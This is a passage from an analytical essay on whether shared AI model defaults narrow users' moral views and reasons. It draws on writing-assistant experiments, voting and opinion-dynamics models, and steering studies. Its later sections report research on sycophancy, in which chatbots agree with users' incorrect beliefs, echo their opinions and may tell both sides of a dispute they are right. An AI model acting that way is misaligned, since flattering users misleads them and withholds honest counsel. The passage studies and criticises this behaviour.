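Ruth's case depends mainly on this kind of influence, and the evidence for it is less direct. *Reactive Writers* (2026) examined how people write when they can see an assistant's suggestions. Writers switched from searching their memories for ideas to evaluating and developing the ideas the assistant offered. Someone working this way could reject half of the assistant's points and still never think of one it had left out.

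In one online experiment, 200 people introduced themselves to others using suggestions from a model that favoured sentences about their interests, their work or hospitality. The results suggest that the suggestions influenced which topics people raised, even though they presumably knew more about themselves than the model did.

The essays about money and happiness show a similar change in the kinds of reasons people give. Abdulhai and colleagues found that heavy users' essays relied more on statistics and expert opinion, while people writing alone drew more on personal experience. Pronouns were about half as common in essays the model had largely written. An essay that favours statistics has little room for personal reasons such as "He raised me".

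There is also evidence from outside the laboratory. A detection tool classed 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a major AI conference, as machine-written, although the conference forbids such reviews and senior researchers in the field can see each reviewer's name. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the reviews of about 9,000 papers that each had one human-written and one machine-written review. Human reviewers were 32% more likely to comment on a paper's relevance. The machine-written reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility and 84% more likely to comment on scalability (whether a method would still work at a larger size). They also gave slightly higher scores on average, 4.43 compared with 4.13.

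The detector may have made some mistakes, and the reviewers who used a model may have differed from those who didn't. Still, the comparison shows how adopting a model's defaults in writing could matter even if nobody's private opinion changes. A conference accepts or rejects a paper based on its reviews. If a fifth of those reviews apply a model's criteria, the criteria influence the outcome even if no reviewer believes in them. The same could happen with letters to a member of parliament, or with a family's emails about where a father should live.

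The evidence in Sourati and colleagues' review, which its journal labels an opinion article, varies by topic. For language, the review cites measurements showing that texts polished by a model reveal less about their writers' politics, personality, gender and age. For reasoning, it cites experiments in which people helped by ChatGPT produced ideas that were more detailed but also more alike. For perspective, the topic closest to moral views, its main experimental evidence about users is the social media study by Jakesch and colleagues. The review also warns that people's thinking may gradually become uniform, but this is a forecast.

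### Similar code, different solutions

Some of the best evidence against strong uptake of the defaults comes from programming. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) analysed 61,565 programs submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, so researchers can check whether solutions have become more alike since AI assistants arrived.

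Users have taken over the defaults in trivial matters. Programmers often need an arbitrary starting number, called a random seed, to make their results repeatable. When ChatGPT came out, about 42% of the programs that set a seed used 42, a joke from Douglas Adams' novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. By May 2026, 92% did. Variable names and the code for loading and plotting data also became more alike.

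Contestants' approaches to the problem remained about as varied as before. This was also true among those who had already competed before ChatGPT's release, so the arrival of newcomers can't explain it. The one sign of convergence was that approaches were somewhat more alike in contests where more of the programs appeared to contain AI-written comments, but this association was about half as strong as the one for surface features of the code.

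Burtch attributes the pattern to what programmers specify and what they leave to the assistant. Someone who cares about winning will choose the method and let the assistant fill in the random seed. On this account, Daniel has little to fear if he has already settled on a care home, knows why, and only wants help wording the letter. If he asks what to do about his father, he also lets the assistant choose the considerations. Burtch accepts that approaches could also converge if people leave them to an assistant because they think it knows better.

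Kaggle also rewards people for finding something their rivals have missed, and soon gives them a score showing whether it worked. People who ask for advice about their parents get neither. The programming study is therefore good evidence that people's wording can become more alike without their ideas doing so, but weaker evidence that this will hold when people ask for moral advice.

### Reading what others wrote with help

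People who never use an assistant still read text written by people who do. If many writers accept the same suggestions, their readers encounter the same opinion from sources that seem independent. Jakesch and colleagues include this effect on readers in what they call "latent persuasion", but their experiment tested only the writers.

Readers could also get a false picture of what other people think. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) defines distortion by how readers perceive a writer and the writer's opinions, rather than by how many words the assistant changed. Suppose Ruth's brother feels strongly that their father should stay in his own house, but sends her an email that an assistant has made even-handed. Ruth may conclude that he doesn't much mind. Neither has changed their mind, but Ruth doesn't see a disagreement that might have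 made her think again.

Abdulhai and colleagues cite research by Yakura and colleagues (2024), who found that people were beginning to use models' characteristic language in speech, though people can adopt a model's vocabulary without adopting its values. Sourati and colleagues cite memory research in which people who recalled an event together reinforced the details they had in common and forgot those that nobody mentioned. They suggest that assistants could have the same effect on millions of people at once, but this extends a finding about small groups to a very different setting.

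### Rejected suggestions and fading effects

Many people ignore at least some of what an assistant offers. About one in four participants in the social media experiment accepted no suggestions, and people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer. In the experiment on money and happiness, 12 of the 55 people with access to a model chose not to generate any of their essay with it, and light users' essays resembled those of people who had written alone. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. When an AI system disagreed with them, they kept their answer about two-thirds of the time.

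Rejecting a suggested sentence may not fully protect someone from its influence. Particle.news reports that in the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, people's attitudes shifted even when they did not accept the suggested text. They had still read it, and might have spent some time deciding what was wrong with it.

How long these effects last is less clear. The experiments on opinions and moral advice measured people's views soon after the task. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reported that research into how long the social media experiment's effects last was still under way. Research on stereotypes gives some reason to expect deep attitudes to return to what they were. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites studies in which examples that contradicted a stereotype briefly reduced people's implicit bias, but lasting change was difficult. Weaker beliefs were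 easier to shift. By analogy, an assistant might permanently change what Amal thinks about standardised tests but only briefly change what he thinks he owes his father.

A brief effect could still matter for people who consult an assistant every day, because they may see the same framing again before the last exposure has worn off. A single-session study can't show whether repetition strengthens the influence or people learn to discount it.

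### A long-term test

Sourati and colleagues say the field lacks longitudinal studies of how reliance on language models affects memory, abstraction and reasoning. Such studies follow the same people over time. Testing premise 2 properly would take a longitudinal study of moral views. Researchers could recruit several thousand people who rarely use assistants and ask them a range of moral questions, including what children owe their parents. Participants would give a verdict and explain their reasons in their own words. The researchers would then give a randomly chosen half regular access to an assistant and repeat the interviews after six months, one year and two years.

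The study would mainly need to test whether the reasons people gave became more alike in the group with assistants than in the group without. Average opinions would not measure this, because they could stay the same while the less common reasons disappeared, or move a long way without people becoming more alike. The interviews would need to be in person, since Sourati and colleagues note that people increasingly use language models to answer open-ended survey questions about their own beliefs.

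People in the comparison group would still receive emails, read articles and talk to relatives influenced by assistants, so the study would probably underestimate the total effect. Researchers could reduce this problem by introducing an assistant in some towns or schools before others. Fewer people in the comparison group would then be surrounded by assisted text, but this would work only in places where assistants aren't already common.

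## Whether differences among users cancel a common influence

Even if users move toward a shared default, their movements might cancel out. Ruth could move one way and Daniel the other, or the two could get different replies because they worded their questions differently. Premise 3 is that such differences don't cancel the common influence. Researchers haven't followed users' moral views for long enough to check, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models. These models can't measure how strong the influence is, but they help identify which differences could cancel it.

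### Five people and one default

Suppose a parliament is considering a law that would make adult children help pay for their parents' care. Five people rate the law from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour). Daniel gives it 20, his neighbour 35, Amal 48, Ruth's brother 60 and Ruth 75. All five discuss it with an assistant whose default answer amounts to 60. In a simple model, each person's view afterwards is:

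later view = (1 − w) × own view + w × default

Here w is uptake, from 0 for no influence to 1 for complete adoption. The formula takes a rule that *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* applies to writing style and adapts it to opinions. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data on moral views.

If w is 0.3, the five move to 32, 42.5, 51.6, 60 and 70.5. They stay in the same order and still disagree, but the gap between Daniel and Ruth shrinks from 55 points to 38.5. Amal crosses the midpoint, so a majority against the law becomes a majority for it.

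Ruth starts above the default and moves down, which offsets part of the others' rise, but the average still goes up from 47.6 to 51.3. It would have stayed the same only if the default had been 47.6, and even then the gap between Daniel and Ruth would have shrunk to 38.5. A default can therefore make people more alike without moving the average.

A shared default moves the average view by w × (default − average), or 3.7 points here, whether there are five users or five million with the same mix of views. Influences that vary at random between users mostly cancel out in a large group. If each conversation moved a user's view by 10 points in a random direction, the average of a million users would typically move by about a hundredth of a point.

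The effect of many conversations depends on whether something keeps drawing people back to their own views. If Daniel and Ruth start each conversation with the views they held at the end of the last one, the gap between them shrinks to about 1.6 points after ten conversations. If Ruth instead keeps returning to a conviction from her upbringing, her view settles at 70.5.

### How many independent judgments are left

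A shared influence also makes people's errors more alike, which reduces how much a group knows. Suppose n people each estimate something, their errors all have variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation r. The variance of their average error is then:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If n people's estimates each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, compared with σ²/n if the estimates were independent. The average is therefore only as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. If r is 0.1, ten people count as 5.3 independent people, a hundred as 9.2 and a thousand as 9.9, and no population counts as more than ten. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the same limit for voting committees and concludes that an extra member of a large committee with this correlation adds almost nothing.

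People's errors are correlated even without assistants. Spiro gave a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If moral judgments were similar, a country would already count as only three to ten independent judges. An assistant that raised the correlation from 0.1 to 0.2 would reduce that number from ten to five.

The best-known result about group judgment is the jury theorem, which the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when people vote independently between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and 98% with 101.

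A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it does not guarantee that their votes are independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, votes can still be correlated through common causes, including shared evidence, shared conditions such as noise or heat, and anything that gives voters the same concepts or perspective. An AI model's default framing belongs in the last group. In *Independent opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four kinds of independence and argue that the kind that applies depends on how people interact and form their opinions.

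A shared influence can limit a group's accuracy even when its members' answers are only weakly correlated. Suppose, for illustration, that a shared framing helps on 80% of questions, where each person independently has a 70% chance of being right, and misleads on the other 20%, where each has a 40% chance. The correlation between any two people's being right is only about 0.06. But the majority of a very large group will almost always be right on the first set of questions and wrong on the second, so it will be right about 80% of the time.

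Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that the jury theorem treats the truth as the last common cause of jurors' votes. In practice, that cause is often evidence they all saw. The same is true of Ruth, Daniel and Amal if they all judge from one page of advice.

However, *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) proves that the theorem's guarantee will almost surely fail for an arbitrary sequence of independent voters, unless the more rational voters get enough extra weight. People may therefore never have had the protection that a shared assistant would undermine. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, and many people would deny that there is one to the question of what children owe their parents.

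### When a group can outvote a mistake

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) relates uptake to correlation in a model where voters sometimes copy an opinion leader. Each voter adopts the leader's choice with probability π and otherwise judges independently. If the leader and all the voters are equally likely to be right, the correlation between any two votes is π², because the votes are linked only when both voters copy. If users followed an assistant 30% of the time, the correlation would be 0.09, and any number of users would count as at most 11 independent judges.

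A large group can still reach the right answer by majority vote if its members sometimes copy a mistaken assistant. Suppose people who judge alone are right 60% of the time, and the assistant they consult is wrong. If they copy it 10% of the time, 54% of them still vote correctly, so the majority is right. If they copy it 30% of the time, only 42% vote correctly, so the majority is wrong. The majority becomes wrong once people copy the assistant more than one time in six.

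In general, the threshold for how often people can copy a mistaken assistant and still have a majority for the right answer is d / (1 + d), where d is the probability that a person judging alone chooses the right answer minus the probability that they choose a wrong one. If 80% of people would answer a two-option question correctly on their own, the threshold is 37.5%. If only 52% would, it is under 4%.

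Below the threshold, users' own judgments do cancel the common influence, at least in a majority vote, and this is an exception to premise 3. This cancellation probably protects people least on contested questions, where those judging alone may do little better than chance. It also requires users' private judgments to be independent, and they seldom fully are.

### Fixed, retrained and personalized models

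The opinion model above keeps the default fixed, but developers may retrain an assistant on what users write or adjust it to each user. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* compares these arrangements for writing style, which it represents as the probabilities of using particular words, constructions and other features. It doesn't model reasoning or moral views, so applying its results to opinions is an analogy.

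The paper considers three mechanisms:

- *Fixed shared model:* everyone uses the same model, which never changes.
- *Retrained shared model:* everyone uses the same model, and its developer keeps updating it on what users write.
- *Personalized models:* each user has a separate model. It learns partly from that user and partly from everyone.

The table applies them to the five views about parents' care. Uptake is again 0.3, all five people count equally in retraining, and each personalized model gets two-thirds of what it learns from its own user. Each row after the first shows where people settle if they keep returning to their original convictions.

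| | Daniel | Neighbour | Amal | Brother | Ruth | Gap between Daniel and Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 35 | 48 | 60 | 75 | 55 |
| Fixed shared model | 32 | 42.5 | 51.6 | 60 | 70.5 | 38.5 |
| Retrained shared model | 28.3 | 38.8 | 47.9 | 56.3 | 66.8 | 38.5 |
| Personalized models | 23.5 | 36.6 | 48.0 | 58.5 | 71.6 | 48.1 |

Retraining moves the default from 60 to the users' average of 47.6. This puts Amal back on the other side of the midpoint and restores the original majority. But the gap between any two people is the same as with the fixed model, because everyone still gives 30% of the weight to a single default. When everyone conforms equally, moving the default doesn't change how strongly it draws people together.

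Retraining restores the average only if everyone counts equally. If Ruth wrote 60% of the new training text and the other four wrote 10% each, the default would settle at 61.3, close to where it began. People who resist the model also gain influence over it. If Daniel ignored the assistant and the other four gave it as much weight as their own views, his views would make up a third of the default instead of a fifth, because the others' writing would partly repeat the default.

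Personalization preserves more of the differences. Let s be the degree of personalization, meaning the share of each model's updates that comes from its own user. Once nothing is changing any more:

view = (1 − w) × own view + w × model

model = s × view + (1 − s) × population average

Substituting the second line into the first gives a gap between any two users that is (1 − w) / (1 − sw) times its original size. With a shared model, the gap is 1 − w times its original size. Relative to a shared model, personalization therefore multiplies squared diversity, the average squared gap between pairs, by 1 / (1 − sw)². If w is 0.5 and s is two-thirds, squared diversity is 56% of its original level with personalization and 25% with a shared model.

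If s is 1, each model learns only from its own user and everyone keeps their original view. This removes the common influence, along with any chance that the assistant would change Daniel's mind for the better. That outcome resembles sycophancy. Real products may personalize much less.

The paper also simulated 100 writers with different levels of conformity. Diversity began at about 0.175 on the paper's scale. In the long run, it was 0.057 without personalization and 0.171 with full personalization. With personalization, diversity fell sharply in the first few rounds and then partly recovered, because the personalized models all started out identical. If opinions behaved the same way, a study done soon after people started using personalized assistants could overstate the lasting loss of diversity.

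### Why people conform more than is best for the group

People choose how closely to follow an AI model, so they might limit the loss themselves. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* gives a reason to expect that they won't. In the paper's model, writers gain from sounding familiar and from being distinct from one another, and they lose by departing from their own style.

Suppose the weights on these three effects are 3, 1 and 1. Each writer then does best by moving two-thirds of the way to the model's style, whatever the others do. They would all do better if they agreed to move only halfway, and squared diversity would be more than twice as high. The difference between two writers benefits both, but a writer who gives it up considers only their own loss. Even someone who ignores the model loses, because the other writers contrast less with them.

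The result depends on people valuing distinctiveness. If they don't, conforming is just useful standardization, and nobody conforms too much. The result also assumes that writers depart from the norm in unrelated ways. When two writers share a quirk, one can become more distinctive if the other conforms.

People seldom hold a moral view to stand out. The closest parallel is that Ruth has little incentive to look for overlooked reasons, since most of the benefit of finding them goes to other people.

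### The lock-in hypothesis

Feedback between users and models could do more harm if people mistake their own views for new evidence. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model a group of users and one AI system that are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Users keep making noisy measurements. The system pools their beliefs and shares the result, which users treat as independent evidence even though it already includes their beliefs. They therefore count the same evidence twice, become too confident, and pass that confidence back to the system.

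The outcome depends on the product of three numbers: how many users there are, how much the system trusts each user's belief, and how much each user trusts the system's. If the product is above 1, confidence recycled between the users and the system grows faster than new evidence comes in, and the group is certain to settle on a false answer. If it is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the truth. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when both trust levels are just above 0.1.

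Even a billion users would not make lock-in inevitable. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. If the system divided a total trust of 1 equally among its users, the number of users would not affect whether lock-in occurred. Lock-in would then require users to trust the system's belief more than their own.

This is a much stronger effect than retraining has in the style model, where differences between people survive. In the style model, people have fixed preferences that they keep returning to. In the lock-in model, they estimate a fact and give more weight to more confident beliefs. Either model could describe Ruth's belief that she owes her father care. The style model fits better if the belief is part of who she is, but if she holds it as a tentative conclusion, a confident assistant could change her mind.

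Qiu and colleagues also used the language model GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate 100 people. Their starting views came from a Reddit debating forum and covered four topics, including whether population decline would be good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an authority, played by the same model, that had seen everyone's views. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. But the simulated people talked to nobody else, received no new evidence and followed instructions about how much to trust the authority. As copies of one model, they may also have been easier to bring into agreement than real people.

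To study real users, the researchers analyzed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and focused on the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. The diversity of these concepts fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo.

They then looked for sudden changes in the trend when a new model version replaced an old one, reasoning that most other influences change gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could examine. Other measures gave mixed results for one of the three. Among the most active 1% of users, all six estimates of the effect of updates on diversity were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

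Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't sure why the drops occurred. A new version might change what people use the model for without changing what they believe. Chatbot messages are also a poor measure of people's convictions, since someone who asks ten questions about tax law may care more about abortion. The data are consistent with a feedback loop, but they don't show that moral views became more alike.

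### Unequal uptake and backlash

All five people in the opening example had the same uptake, but real users differ. Suppose only Amal, who is undecided, gives the assistant any weight. He moves from 48 to 51.6 and changes the majority, while the gap between Daniel and Ruth stays at 55. A researcher who measured only that gap would miss this change. This case may be realistic, since Ikeda found that advice had more influence on people who have trouble making decisions.

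Unequal uptake can also leave one person isolated, even though disagreement remains. If Daniel ignores the assistant and everyone else has an uptake of 0.6, the other four end up within 16 points of one another. The person whose view was closest to Daniel's moves from 15 points away to 30.

Some users may react to the default by moving away from it. If half of all users moved away as far as the other half moved toward it, and both halves started with the same mix of views, the average view wouldn't change. If only a fifth moved away, the average would still shift toward the default by 60% as much as it would with no backlash.

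Backlash requires people to notice what they are reacting against, and few participants did in the social media experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. The default still influences people who rebel against it, because a different default would have led them to different views.

Replies can vary too, since users word their questions differently and may reveal what they already think. Suppose the assistant's answer to each person is halfway between that person's view and the common default. With an uptake of 0.3, the common default then has a weight of only 0.15. If the assistant agreed with everyone, the weight would be zero. Random variation in replies doesn't reduce the weight, because it averages out across many users.

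### Friends, institutions and rival assistants

People also listen to friends, relatives and institutions, but these don't necessarily weaken the common influence. Suppose everyone gives the assistant a weight of 0.2 and the average view of the people around them a weight of 0.3. Those people use the assistant too, so they pass on some of its influence. Once views settle, the population's average has moved about 29% of the way to the assistant's default, instead of the 20% expected from its direct weight alone.

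*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a standard model of social learning, in which people repeatedly average the views of those they listen to. If everyone is at least indirectly connected, they all end up agreeing even without an assistant. The paper then adds an AI system that trains on people's current views and feeds a combined view back to them. People still end up agreeing, even though they rely on the system to different degrees. In this model, whom people listen to and how much they rely on the AI therefore influence what they agree on, but neither prevents agreement. Real societies have argued about morality for centuries without agreeing, so the model probably overstates how easily people give up their views.

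Acemoglu and colleagues judge the final agreement by how closely it matches the average of what everyone knew at the start. If the system updates slowly enough, some ways of weighting its training data bring people closer to that average across a wide range of social networks. If it updates too quickly, no weighting does so reliably, because the system keeps training on views it has already influenced. The problem can be worse in a segregated society, where members of the majority mostly reinforce one another and supply most of the training data.

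An outside influence keeps people's views varied only if it differs from person to person. If all five people in the example attended one church that opposed the law, the church might cancel the assistant's effect on their average view while drawing their views even closer together. If they attended five different churches, each person could keep returning to a different view.

Competing assistants with different defaults can also narrow the range of people's views. Suppose users are split at random between one assistant with a default of 60 and another with a default of 40. The average hardly moves, because the two defaults are on either side of it. But the standard deviation of people's views falls from 19.1 to about 13.7, compared with 13.4 when everyone uses the same assistant. Each assistant draws its own users' views closer together, and the difference between two moderate defaults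 restores little of the lost variation.

Rival assistants preserve much more variety if people choose one that suits their outlook. If Daniel and his neighbour used an assistant with a default of 25 and the others kept the one with a default of 60, the standard deviation would be 18.0. People would meet fewer opposing views, but the population would keep most of its range.

Acemoglu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about learning. In their model, several local systems, each drawing on people who know about a particular topic, reliably improve what the population learns. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. The local systems help because they have different sources. Models from different companies may give users few separate sources if they are trained on much of the same text.

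### Reasons that nobody mentions

The 100-point scale suits verdicts better than reasons. Suppose 20% of people would mention what children owe their parents if they thought on their own about a case like Ruth's, and the assistant never mentions it. If everyone's chance of mentioning it moves 30% of the way toward the assistant's, the figure falls to 14%. No one's chance rises to offset the fall, because no one can start below the assistant's default of zero.

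The reverse happens with considerations the assistant always raises. If half of people would think of the father's safety on their own, 65% now consider it. Each person may therefore weigh more reasons than before, while reasons become less varied across the population.

Premise 3 is therefore more likely to hold for reasons than for verdicts. People on both sides of a verdict can offset one another, a majority can outvote an occasional mistake, and users who dislike a recommendation can reject it. These protections help little when a reason is missing, because users can't react against something they never saw.

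## Prompting, personalization and training for a range of views

Ruth could have recovered her missing reason with one sentence asking the assistant to answer as someone who believes that children owe their parents care. It would very likely have written a good page about that debt. Changing an assistant's answers with instructions like this is called steering. If enough people steered in enough directions, premise 3 would be false, because their differences would cancel out the common default.

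Users can easily steer a model's verdict, because someone who dislikes a recommendation knows what to ask for. Daniel, for example, can ask for the case against a care home. The model's framing of a question is harder to steer, because users have to notice what it leaves out. Daniel can't ask about filial debt unless he has already thought of it.

### Asking for a different outlook

Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, tested whether a model can take on a country's moral outlook. They gave six small open-weight models a questionnaire that scores people on five concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) and compared the results with those of 1,282 Norwegians. Three models passed a check for attentive answers. When these three were told to answer as an adult Norwegian, without a description of Norwegians'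 moral views, the distance between their scores and the Norwegian average fell by roughly a quarter to a half (44% to 77% in squared distance). For two of the other three models, the answers hardly changed under any instruction.

This result is about the average Norwegian, so it doesn't show that a model can represent a user with unusual views. The models also only answered questions about how much each listed consideration matters. They never had to raise a consideration themselves, which is the step that went wrong for Ruth.

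How well steering works also depends on the model's training. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes a model's default from its steerability, meaning its ability to faithfully express a view it is told to take. A model can favour one view by default and still argue well for any other. The researchers tested whether training that changes the default also damages steerability by training GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one side in everyday dilemmas with two reasonable options, such as an individualist one and a collectivist one.

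The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. As training went on, instructions to take the other side gradually stopped working, even on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training. The models were mostly not refusing. On most questions where steering failed, they also couldn't identify which of two answers expressed the requested view. A little training on that recognition task brought both abilities in Llama 3.1 back from near zero to over 90%, and its default mostly stayed the same. (The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, which may explain part of the recovery.)

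Companies don't train their assistants on only one side of one value, so this was a stress test. It still gives reason to doubt that a well-phrased request will always work. A user who asks for an unfamiliar outlook may also be unable to tell a faithful account from a poor one.

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness in 20 recent models. Simulated users brought the same tasks, such as planning a trip or getting financial advice, but had different needs. Models that did well on the tasks didn't reliably meet those needs, even though the test counted a need only after the user had expressed it. The needs were practical, such as a simpler explanation, so the result may not apply to moral outlooks.

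None of these studies counted how many people write such instructions or change an assistant's settings. That number matters as much as how well steering works, because even if steering worked perfectly, 19 in 20 users would still get the default if only one in 20 tried it.

### When the assistant agrees with everyone

A sycophantic assistant can also tailor its answers to the user's views without any instruction, and this is the strongest reason to doubt premise 3. If Ruth, Daniel and Amal each hear their own views repeated back, assistants will produce many private echo chambers instead of one common view.

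In an early test, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (*Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, 2024) rewrote 333 opinionated tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change and feminism as messages to five chatbots, then marked each reply as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios ranging from 1.63 to 6.22 across the five.

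A chatbot with fixed opinions could also agree more often than it disagreed. Of the 333 messages, 199 were for the position they discussed and 134 were against it, so a chatbot that supported all four positions would have a ratio of about 1.5. The average ratio is well above that, but the lowest is barely above it. All five models are long out of date.

More recent research has found the same tendency. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of seven model families in which a simple statement of opinion led models to agree with an incorrect belief 63.7% of the time on average. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) cites research in which chatbots endorsed users' views significantly more often than human peers did.

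Moral disputes need a different test because there is no answer key. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes one method, which is to give a model the same dispute twice, told once from each side. If the model finds the narrator blameless both times, it is probably agreeing with whoever is speaking. If Ruth and her brother fell out over their father's care and each consulted an assistant, both could be told they were in the right.

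Personalization can make the problem worse. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often 14 models agreed with claims they should have corrected, qualified or resisted. They used 3,298 messages from invented users and varied what the model saw before each message. The table shows how the rate of agreement changed compared with when the model saw the message alone.

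| What the model saw first | Change in inappropriate agreement, percentage points |
|---|---|
| A short profile of the user | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| A long conversation that revealed a user's personality, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long technical conversation, without a profile | −1.45 |

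All 14 models became more agreeable when they saw the user's own profile, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o mini). A different user's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message.

A seven-point increase is far too small to cancel a common default by itself. Before the models saw any profile, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so some assistants may echo their users a great deal and others hardly at all. But the test included only claims that called for some challenge. Agreeing with Ruth that she owes her father care probably wouldn't count as a failure, so assistants could echo moral convictions more often than these figures suggest.

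### Different verdicts with the same reasons

An assistant can agree with what each user says and still frame the question the same way for all of them. Suppose Ruth writes that she has decided to take her father in, and Daniel writes that he has chosen a care home for his. A sycophantic assistant tells Ruth she is right because her father will be safe with family nearby, and tells Daniel he is right because his father will be safe with nurses nearby. Both become more confident, but the assistant has treated each decision as a question of safety and has not mentioned what a child owes a parent.

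If Ruth had written that she owed her father care for bringing her up, the assistant would probably have agreed with that too. But people seldom set out their whole moral outlook when they ask about stairs and medication, so a sycophantic assistant can preserve the views they state and still apply its default views to everything else.

Models may be less likely to echo users who are undecided. *SWAY* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models were substantially more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions, and even more so when the statements were in the first person. Amal, who has no opinion yet, is likely to ask a question. The model's default would then have the most influence on people like him and could lead them to a common view, while users who have made up their minds would hear their own views repeated.

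The evidence for this combination is indirect. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that two models can often disagree about who is to blame and still draw on much the same reasons, but they compared different models rather than different users of one model. To test this directly, researchers could describe the same family dispute to an assistant many times, changing only the user's stated opinion, and record which reasons appear in the replies.

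### When difference is rewarded

Suppose Daniel suspects he got the same answer as everyone else and asks for a different one. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models can avoid one another's answers when they have a reason to. The researchers asked 301 Americans and 16 models to name a city, a colour, a flower and nine other things. One group of people only had to give a valid answer. A second group could earn a bonus by matching a randomly chosen partner, and a third by answering differently from theirs. The models got equivalent instructions, with an unspecified "reward" instead of money. The table shows how often two answers matched.

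| Who answered | No reward for matching or differing | Matching rewarded | Difference rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

In the first column, which is the closest to ordinary use, even two different models matched more than twice as often as two people. The models responded to the rewards. They were much better than people at finding a common answer but worse at avoiding one. Their written reasoning often included the right strategy for avoiding a match, which was to pick something obscure, but two copies of the same model still picked the same thing about a quarter of the time.

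The models could produce alternative answers. When each model listed up to 100 valid answers and then chose one at random, two copies of the same model gave the same answer only 12% of the time, and two different models did so 4% of the time. Giving the models the age, occupation and other characteristics of real participants reduced matching less. When the models were rewarded for differing, this didn't reduce matching between different models.

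Naming a flower is very different from advising someone about a parent. The questions contained no personal details, whereas Daniel's description of his father would make his answer at least somewhat different from Ruth's. Still, the results suggest some practical advice. Using a different model cut matching from 58% to 37%, asking for a different answer cut it to 27%, and doing both cut it to 9%. Daniel could also ask for a long list of considerations and start reading from the bottom.

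### Restoring variety by prompting

In *Beyond the Hivemind*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tried a more elaborate way to get varied answers to the open-ended questions that Jiang and colleagues had collected. They first told a model to invent a random persona and answer as that person, then changed how the model chose each word.

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Raising a setting called temperature makes these probabilities more equal, so the model uses unlikely words more often, but at high temperatures it also starts to choose words that make no sense. Fu and colleagues avoided this by discarding the least likely words before raising the temperature. For example, if four words have probabilities of 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and the rule is to keep the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities total more than 90%, the fourth word is discarded. At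 a temperature of 4, the other three have probabilities of about 44%, 30% and 27%.

Across five small open-weight models, two changes together reduced the average similarity between a model's answers to the same question from about 0.85 to 0.65. Neither change alone brought it below 0.7. The similarity between different models' answers also fell, from above 0.7 to well below 0.6. An automated judge gave the answers an average of about 7 out of 10 for coherence even at the highest temperatures.

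That is a large drop, to below the level that Schaeffer and colleagues found typical of answers with different ideas. But a persona also changes a text's style. If a sailor and a schoolteacher both tell Ruth to think about her father's safety, their answers may score as quite different even though they give the same reason. Fu and colleagues found some sign of this problem. The models' descriptions of their personas varied considerably more than the answers they wrote as those personas.

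Most users couldn't apply the full method, which requires control over how the model selects words. They could ask the model to answer as a random persona, such as a sailor, but Ruth may not want advice about her father from an imaginary character.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Developers can do more than users, because they decide what happens when nobody asks for anything special. Dierking and colleagues cite a 2024 roadmap by Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, which distinguishes three ways for a model to serve people who disagree. Each would give a different kind of answer to someone who asks whether they should take in an ageing father:

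- *Presenting the range of reasonable views:* "Some people believe you owe him care because he raised you. Others think you owe him only what you have promised, or that you should choose whatever leaves the family best off."
- *Being steerable:* if the user asks for a view based on family duty, the assistant answers, "He looked after you when you couldn't look after yourself, and now it is your turn."
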